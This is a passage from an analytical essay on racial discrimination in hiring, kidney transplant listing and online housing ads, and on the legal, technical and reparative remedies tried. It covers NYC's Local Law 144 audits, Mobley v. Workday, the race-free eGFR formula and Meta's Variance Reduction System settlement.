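Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters measured discrimination company by company in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost because of this disparity.

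This concentration makes inspection more valuable, because a regulator that could identify the worst fifth of companies and stop them discriminating would remove nearly half the problem. The companies' gaps also persisted over time and across locations, which suggests that they reflect company practice more than the prejudice of a few managers.

Gaps tended to be smaller at companies that were more profitable, centralised their recruiting or held federal contracts. Centralisation may help by leaving individual managers less discretion. But these are correlations, and centralised firms could differ from others in many ways, including industry, which alone accounted for about half the variation in gaps between companies.

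The evidence on federal contracts is stronger. A 1965 executive order required contractors to take active steps to recruit and promote people from under-represented groups, known as affirmative action, and allowed the government to inspect them. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller followed the same workplaces as they came under these rules and left them. The Black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the rules first applied, and it kept growing at a similar pace after they stopped applying. Miller thinks this was partly because employers had learned better ways to screen applicants. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so contractors no longer have these duties on race.

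Some well-meant rules have backfired. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, partly to help Black applicants. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested them in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018) by sending about 15,000 fictitious applications in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants' advantage in callbacks grew from 7% to 43%. These employers had apparently started using race to guess who had a record.

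Removing names from applications has also disappointed. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon studied a French trial in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015) and found that participating companies became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when they couldn't see names. The companies had volunteered, and many had probably been making allowances for minority candidates, which anonymity prevented. Both rules hid information to make decisions fairer, much like deleting race from a model's data, and this approach worked no better in institutions than in software.

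### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool each year for differences by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 would satisfy this law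 by publishing the number, though the employer might still be breaking other discrimination laws.

Few employers have published audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits posted up to early November 2024. They found 116, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

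Many of the missing companies may be within the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight can therefore decide the law doesn't apply. Lucas Wright and colleagues, whose earlier search Gerchick and colleagues describe, call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The exemption also relies on a person involved in the decision to catch the software's bias, which Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment gives reason to doubt.

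The published audits are hard to interpret. Of the 116, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group were selected, and another *x* applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

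when all *x* belong to that group. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. If 50 more applicants didn't state their race and all were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 (30%) to 95/150 (63%), and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

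Even the reported ratios don't look reassuring, since 53% of audits included at least one below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of them, a non-white group trailed white applicants, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

An employer can also publish audit results that include none of its own applicants, because the law lets auditors pool data from several companies. When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can't detect bias in the tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores.

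Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and the reports seldom made clear whether the tool had changed between audits. The law has produced new information, but that information is weaker evidence of reduced discrimination than the laboratory tests of debiasing methods.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Employers that break the law can be fined up to $1,500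 per violation per day, but fines deter few companies if complaints don't reach the department.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money and staff and a new data analysis division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the priorities of the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. These changes should improve compliance, but even perfect enforcement would mostly produce more complete disclosures, because the law still sets no threshold for employers to meet. Illinois has gone further. Since 1 January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (National Law Review, 2026).

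### Suing the company that makes the software

Fines under Local Law 144 don't compensate rejected applicants, but a successful lawsuit could. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

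A software company's obvious defence is that it doesn't hire anybody. The United States District Court, N.D. California, dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Six months later, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the court let much of the amended version proceed. Judge Rita Lin noted that federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and that employers can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated hiring to Workday.

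Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and found that Mobley had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intends it. This is close to Macpherson's idea of institutional racism. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which makes private suits like Mobley's more important.

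In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly. Workday says the allegations are false and that its technology considers qualifications, not protected traits. But Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and models picked up this kind of clue to race in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

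The parties now dispute who can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally let older applicants bring their age claims as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, including one for race. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company says that employers configure the features and make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison, if sound, counts against the plaintiffs, but it is based on what applicants reported and doesn't compare rejection rates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

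No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Three years of litigation have produced a legal theory under which a software supplier can be liable, but no one has been compensated. The theory could still change behaviour before a verdict, because one supplier may serve thousands of employers (Workday claims more than 11,500 organisations) and a single finding against it could be very expensive. But such lawsuits are rare, partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI. Rules requiring notice, like those in New York and Illinois, help with that.

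### Which duties suit which company

If Workday or an employer builds its tool on a chatbot, the company that supplies the model also matters. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues divide the duties between providers, which make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it in their own work. The table gives their main proposals.

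| | What it should disclose | What it should study or test |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which deployers use its models, and in what fields | How its training decisions affect bias in finished products, and whether its safeguards withstand attack |
| Deployer | What it uses the system for, how it personalises answers and, at least to auditors, which social groups its users belong to | How the system treats people before and after launch, using real and invented cases and both internal and outside testers |

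The division follows from what each company can know. OpenAI can't foresee every use of its models, so requiring the models to select equal shares of each group would mean little. An employer knows what job it is filling and who has applied. Disclosing a provider's customers addresses a different problem, since without it the provider and deployer can each blame the other when a product discriminates. It would also reveal when many employers depend on one model, in which case the same fault could lead several of them to reject the same applicant.

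Raman and colleagues call it impossible to debias a general-purpose model. For example, a model trained to avoid racist language might be no use for finding old clauses in property deeds that barred Black people from buying homes. This shows that one setting can't suit every task, but the screening experiments suggest that a deployer can sometimes correct a model for a particular task. Their argument is better understood as a reason to make that correction near the point of use.

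Testing after launch needs more than a form for reporting problems, because users can't see when somebody else gets better advice. Regular comparisons across many users could reveal these differences, but they require information about race that some people, such as non-citizens, may have good reason not to give. Raman and colleagues propose keeping this data separate and restricting access to it.

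Supporters of disclosure accept that it doesn't guarantee accountability, and Local Law 144 shows how little it can achieve without enforcement or a standard to meet. Their best evidence for disclosure is the retest of the companies named in Gender Shades, where outsiders chose the test and the companies couldn't exempt themselves.

The European Union's AI Act already divides duties similarly. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and tell candidates that it is in use. The Act also gives people the right to complain to a regulator and, for certain decisions, to receive an explanation. Under strict conditions, companies may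 process sensitive data, including ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, which could reduce the gaps that undermined New York's audits.

The Act also has weaknesses. Providers of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance, which leaves them some of the discretion that Balayn and Gürses object to. An early draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", but the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". The final wording is more realistic, but it gives companies more room to argue that they did enough.

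The high-risk duties for hiring systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, there can be no evidence of whether they work. Older European law against racial discrimination still covers employers, whatever software they use.

### The kidney formula and the waiting list

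In American medicine, people corrected a formula and also repaired some of the harm it had done. The formula isn't a generative model, but it is simple enough that the effect of each step is easy to see.

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from age, sex, and a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. A lower estimate means worse kidney function. A formula published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function. In the United States, an adult can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate falls to 20 or dialysis begins.

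Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same blood test result, age and sex, and the formula gives both an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is above the cutoff of 20. The Black patient would start to accrue waiting time only when the unadjusted figure fell to 20 / 1.159 = 17.3. If kidney function was declining by 3 points a year, the Black patient would lose about 11 months of waiting time compared with a white patient who qualified at 20.

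The technical repair came in 2021, when Lesley Inker and colleagues published new formulas that omitted race, and a task force of two leading kidney organisations recommended that laboratories adopt one immediately. Omitting race changed the errors but didn't eliminate them. In Inker's data, the old formula typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one typically underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate. The change was partly a choice about which errors to accept, and an underestimate does less harm than an overestimate to a patient hoping to join the transplant waiting list.

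A recommendation still left each hospital to decide whether to use formulas that include race. In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, prohibited hospitals from using them when listing patients. The ban did not help patients who had already been credited with too little waiting time.

From January 2023, the network separately required kidney programmes to notify their patients, search for Black patients whom the old formula had held back, and apply to have those patients' waiting time backdated. Programmes had a year to do this. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black patients had received extra waiting time, averaging two years, by the middle of March.

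Changing the formula could not have restored that time, and without a new formula, hospitals would have had to backdate waiting times for every new patient, so neither measure could have replaced the other. The remedy came too late for patients who had died, and it couldn't help people whom no doctor had referred for a transplant. It also created no extra kidneys, so moving some patients up the list moved others down.

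### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang argue that the usual fairness methods preserve existing inequality because they try to make algorithms neutral in a society that isn't. They want designers to build systems that deliberately identify and undo harms that long predate algorithms, with attention to how race, gender and other sources of disadvantage combine. Where a system can't do that, they would sometimes get rid of it.

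For example, a hypothetical employer interviews applicants who score at least 68. Two applicants with equal ability score 70 and 66. The second is Black and went to a poorly funded school, which lowered her score by 4 points. A model that treats scores equally rejects her. A reparative model could add the 4 points back, or the employer could drop the parts of the score that mostly measure schooling.

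American law treats those two options differently. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race. Employers have more freedom to drop a criterion that predicts performance poorly, as long as they drop it for everyone. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve training places for Black workers under a temporary, voluntary plan to open up jobs long closed to them. But in 2023 it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and in 2025 it held that white and other majority-group workers don't face a higher standard of proof when they sue for discrimination. Although the 2023 ruling concerned universities, a company that openly built racial preferences into its software today would be taking a large legal risk.

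The main moral objection is that the burden falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as the white applicant who loses an interview. A second objection is that race is a rough guide to disadvantage, since a wealthy Black applicant might benefit while a poor white one doesn't. Defenders can answer that the present arrangement also burdens blameless people, namely the Black applicants whose scores reflect worse schools. This is a fair reply to the first objection but less effective against the second, which supports measuring schooling or family wealth directly. Such measures, however, would miss discrimination that affects Black people at every income, including the résumé discrimination that Kline, Rose and Walters found.

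The kidney remedy avoids much of this dispute even though it applied only to Black patients. The formula had disadvantaged them because of their race, and old test results could show roughly how much time each had lost. Nobody can calculate so precisely how much segregated schooling harmed one job applicant. Reparation is therefore easiest to justify where records link a person's loss to a specific rule. But limiting it to such cases favours people whose institutions kept good records and excludes patients who were never tested.

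Some language models favored Black applicants in Karvonen and Marks's tests, but this has little in common with what Davis, Williams and Yang propose. As far as anyone knows, no designer chose that preference as a remedy, and applicants cannot know about it or contest it.

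## Whether technical fixes displace institutional reform

The last of the critics' four claims, that technical fixes displace institutional reform, is hard to test because nobody can observe how much reform would have happened without the fix. If an institution fails to reform after adopting a fix, that is only weak evidence of displacement, since many reforms fail for unrelated reasons.

Even if a fix does displace reform, it may still do more good than harm. In the earlier example of a city where chatbots cause 20 of 100 cases of steering a year, a programme of testing and fines would help 50 families on its own, or 40 after a chatbot fix. If the programme has a 60% chance of going ahead without the fix, it helps 30 families on average. With the fix, the average is

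20 + 40 × *r*

where *r* is the programme's new chance of going ahead. The fix does net harm only if *r* falls below 25%. If chatbots caused just 4 of the 100 cases, however, the average would be 4 + 48 × *r*, and a fall from 60% to below about 54% would be enough. Displacement therefore matters most for fixes that achieve little by themselves, which are the kind Offert and Phan criticise.

A fix could displace reform by reassuring the public, by satisfying regulators, or by drawing money and staff away from harder work.

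### Reassuring the public

White Americans tend to think that a company with a diversity policy treats minorities fairly, even after seeing evidence that it doesn't. In *Presumed Fair*, Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) tested this with six experiments. In the first, 245 white adults read about an investment company, Smith & Simon. Some saw its diversity statement and others saw a similarly worded mission statement. Some then learned that the company had promoted 28% of its white employees but only 10% of its minority employees. Others learned that it had promoted 25% of each group, and the rest saw no figures. Everyone read a news article, written to make discrimination plausible but not certain, about a Black broker who was suing the company.

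Participants then rated how fairly the company treated racial minorities, and those who had read the diversity statement rated it as fairer. Few can have missed the unequal figures, since 91% of those who saw them correctly said that the company did not promote the two groups equally. In later experiments, diversity training, awards and programmes at participants' own workplaces made white people and men less likely to recognise discrimination and harsher towards employees who complained of it.

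The effect extends to groups with lower status. Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found in *It's fair for us* that when a company offered diversity training, women thought it was fairer to women and were less supportive of a sexism lawsuit against it. In another study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*, diversity awards swayed Latino participants who already believed that society is just, but generally not those who doubted it.

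A company's announcement that it has debiased its chatbot resembles a diversity statement, because both describe an effort rather than a result. But someone who thinks OpenAI treats people fairly may still want the law to ensure it, and these experiments did not measure support for new laws.

People may also react less strongly to discrimination when software is responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, with more than 3,900 participants from Canada, Norway and the United States, according to the blog post *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, apparently because they doubted that prejudice could motivate a machine. They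 were also less likely to hold the company legally liable.

If that holds for race, reformers could lose support as soon as a decision moves from a manager to a model, before anyone has fixed anything. But Bigman and colleagues found that companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. This might limit how much a debiasing announcement reassures people.

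Bigman later co-wrote *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), which reports a contrary result. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. The paper is a short conference abstract, so it carries less weight than the eight published studies, but it makes the outrage effect look less dependable.

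To test reassurance directly, researchers would tell a random half of participants that a company had debiased its chatbot, show all participants the same evidence of remaining bias, and then ask whether they supported regulation. Kaiser and colleagues asked about fairness inside a company, and Bigman and colleagues compared algorithms with people, so their results can't substitute for that test.

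### Symbolic compliance

Regulators and judges might accept a technical fix as proof that a company has obeyed the law. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, studied a similar problem in employment, where employers respond to civil rights law by creating visible structures, such as diversity offices and grievance procedures, that may or may not change how they treat people. Compliance is symbolic when the structures leave that treatment unchanged.

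Kaiser and colleagues summarise a 2011 study in which Edelman and four co-authors examined more than 1,000 federal civil rights decisions from a 35-year period. Judges increasingly treated the existence of diversity structures as evidence that an employer was complying with the law, without asking whether the structures worked.

This is stronger evidence of displacement than the experiments, because real plaintiffs' cases depended on these rulings. It still lacks a comparison, so nobody can say how many plaintiffs would have won if judges had been more sceptical. Some employers' procedures may have improved over those 35 years, and the mix of cases reaching judgment may have changed.

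A company could cite a good score on a bias test in court, as employers have cited their grievance procedures. New York City's hiring law somewhat encourages this, since an employer can comply by publishing an audit even if the result is terrible.

### Competition for money and staff

A company with a fixed budget for fairness can spend it on fine-tuning a model or on compensating people, and fine-tuning is easier to finish and to announce. To show that fine-tuning had displaced compensation, researchers would need to compare spending over time at companies that adopted a technical fix and at similar companies that didn't. Without that comparison, a fall in other anti-racist spending at the companies that adopted the fix might just reflect a bad year.

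Technical fixes can also compete for a regulator's time. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta, the owner of Facebook, required government lawyers to meet the company every month in the second half of 2022 to discuss developing and testing a technical fix. The lawyers could have spent that time on other landlords, lenders or platforms, but it is hard to call this a diversion from enforcement because the fix was the remedy the government wanted.

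### The complaint against Meta

The case began in August 2018, when an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint about housing advertisements on Facebook. HUD issued a formal charge in March 2019. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day.

Before the Justice Department brought *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance had already limited the audiences that housing advertisers could select. The government's main concern was how Meta then delivered the ads. According to the department's summary of the case, the government alleged that Meta's own algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race when they chose which users would see a housing ad. Researchers had found racially skewed audiences even when advertisers asked for a balanced one. Some advertisers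 interviewed by ProPublica were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

The skew arises in an automatic auction. Each time a user could see an ad, Meta's system ranks the competing ads by

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user will act + quality score

If the system predicts that 3% of one group will click on an ad but only 2% of another, the advertiser must bid one and a half times as much to compete equally for the second group. The ad can therefore reach mostly white people even if nobody selects its audience by race.

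Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to teach the law to several groups of staff, including machine-learning engineers. The settlement lists no compensation for people who had missed housing ads. The main remedy was technical. Meta had to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, which compares the users who could have seen an ad with those who did.

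The comparison uses impressions, meaning each display of an ad to somebody. For race, the measure is

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

Each group's expected share is based on how many ads of any kind its eligible users had recently seen. Suppose the expected shares are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the actual ones are 12%, 16%, 62% and 10%. The variance is ½ × (8 + 4 + 12 + 0) = 12%, so 12% of the impressions would have to go to different groups to match the expected shares. When variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates the groups' shares from surnames and zip codes.

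### What the outside checks found

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. The consulting firm Guidehouse would check Meta's reports every four months. Meta proposed the firm, the government consented, and Meta paid the fees.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024, found that Meta had met every target. The table gives the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

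| Variance | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Guidehouse recalculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied and tested Meta's method on artificial data, so it could catch errors in the calculations more easily than errors in the totals.

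*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent check. The researchers bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched Meta's system on. The ads were really for other things, such as a hair product, golf and universities, because Meta's rules require real housing ads to be labelled. The researchers chose audiences from North Carolina's voter records to infer viewers' race from where they lived.

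In all 18 tests on race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Imana and colleagues did not know Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them from ads run with the system on. This biases the results somewhat in the system's favor, but the raw figures also changed a lot. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it, close to the estimated expected share of 42%.

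However, over all 36 pairs, including those on gender, Meta's system cut the number of people each ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. Lawyers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The researchers then tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore resulted from Meta's design, and fairness did not require it.

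The settlement allowed this outcome because it counted impressions rather than people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no gender variance. An ad with 1,000 impressions also counts the same toward the targets as one with a million. Judging by the distribution of about 33,000 political ads, Meta could have met the main racial target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads, which would account for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and have no evidence that Meta did it.

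### The same fix, ordered and voluntary

Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad, this time labelled as a job or credit ad. The audience was 55–60% Black, so the voluntary version had changed the audience's makeup only slightly compared with no fix.

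This is unusually close to a fair comparison between a fix Meta was ordered to make and one it made voluntarily, because the ad and the underlying system are the same. But it covers only one ad and three audiences. Meta never published targets for the voluntary fix, so nobody outside the company can say whether it was failing or doing what Meta intended.

| | DALL·E 2's prompt rewriting | Meta's job and credit ads | Meta's housing ads |
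|---|---|---|---|
| Who required it | Nobody | Nobody | A court-approved settlement |
| Published measure of success | None | None | Variance targets |
| Who checked it | Users, by trickery | Independent researchers | Guidehouse and independent researchers |
| Result | Users 12 times more likely to report diverse people, by OpenAI's count | Test audience 55–60% Black, against 60–65% with no fix | Test audience 43–44% Black, against 60–65% with no fix |

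A fix can also work without an order. The companies named in the Gender Shades audit were not ordered to improve their software, but they improved it greatly after outsiders published its error rates. In both that case and the case of Meta's housing ads, there was a public number that somebody outside the company could test.

### Evidence and standards for later cases

Technical work can also make reform more likely. A duty not to discriminate is hard to enforce in an ad auction that runs every time someone opens Facebook. The variance formula turned that duty into a figure that a reviewer could calculate and a court could enforce. Without a measure like this, the Justice Department might have obtained a promise from Meta but would have struggled to tell whether Meta was keeping it.

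The formula also limited Meta's obligations. The Fair Housing Act protects seven characteristics, including disability and national origin, and Meta's system covers two. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for civil rights lawyers and enforcement agencies, Ebadolahi (2025) turned the findings of Imana and colleagues into minimum standards for the next such system. She wants companies to count people reached, protect every group the law covers, avoid levelling down, and give independent auditors enough data to check the results. In this case, a technical fix aided reform instead of displacing it, because its flaws gave reformers a more exact list of demands.

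The settlement also did not stop people from suing Meta. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, filed a *Complaint* (2025) in Washington, D.C., about ads for higher education, which Meta's system does not cover. It alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. Researchers had earlier found skewed delivery of education ads. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case (Washington Lawyers' Committee, *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*). Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, calls it the first challenge to racial segregation in Meta's education ads.

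Campaigners were not reassured, but the settlement released Meta from the federal government's claims as soon as the system was in place. Every settlement involves a bargain of this kind, but here the government gave up the chance of a judgment against Meta in exchange for a fix whose weaknesses researchers documented only later.

### After June 2026

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have said publicly what happened to the system after the settlement's planned end. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' policies, still listed Meta's rule on labelling special categories of ads when it last checked on 9 July 2026. The label switches the system on, but the rule's presence doesn't show whether the system still runs or how well it works. If oversight ended on schedule, no outside reviewer is now required to check, and the fix Meta was ordered to make is now voluntary.

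The law around it has also weakened. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that HUD withdrew its guidance on digital housing ads, effective September 2025, after reviewing which guidance the law required and how much work it created for companies. In January 2026 HUD proposed removing its rules on disparate impact in housing. Its reason, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), was that courts, not agencies, should decide such questions.

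HUD withdrew after Meta installed its fix, but it would very probably have done so even if Meta had never built anything, so the timing is not good evidence of displacement. Neither of HUD's reasons depends on software having solved the problem, and the changes followed a new president's orders across many areas of civil rights. Some states have moved the other way. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying that civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending and employment.

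### From advertisements to generated answers

Meta's system ranks existing ads rather than generating content, but a similar settlement could work for a chatbot that recommends neighbourhoods. Suppose 40% of the areas it suggests to white buyers are mostly white, compared with 25% for otherwise identical Black buyers. A regulator could require the company to reduce the 15-point gap to less than 5 points. Checking compliance would be easier than it was with Meta, since a reviewer could send the prompts and read the answers without asking the company for totals or guessing anyone's race from a surname.

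Passing a test would also show less about a chatbot than about a housing ad system, because an ad has one fixed form, while a buyer can describe the same needs to a chatbot in many ways, or in a dialect the test leaves out. A company that knew the test prompts could train its model to do well on them. The reviewer would have to keep changing the prompts, and the company would have to agree to meet a target on prompts it hadn't seen.

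Image generators fit this model much less well. The Fair Housing Act gave the Justice Department grounds to sue over housing ads, but no comparable law governs the race of a lawyer in a generated image. Meta's formula also needs an expected share, and nobody has agreed on one for such pictures. Fixes to portraits are therefore likely to stay voluntary for now, with companies free to choose or drop their own targets.
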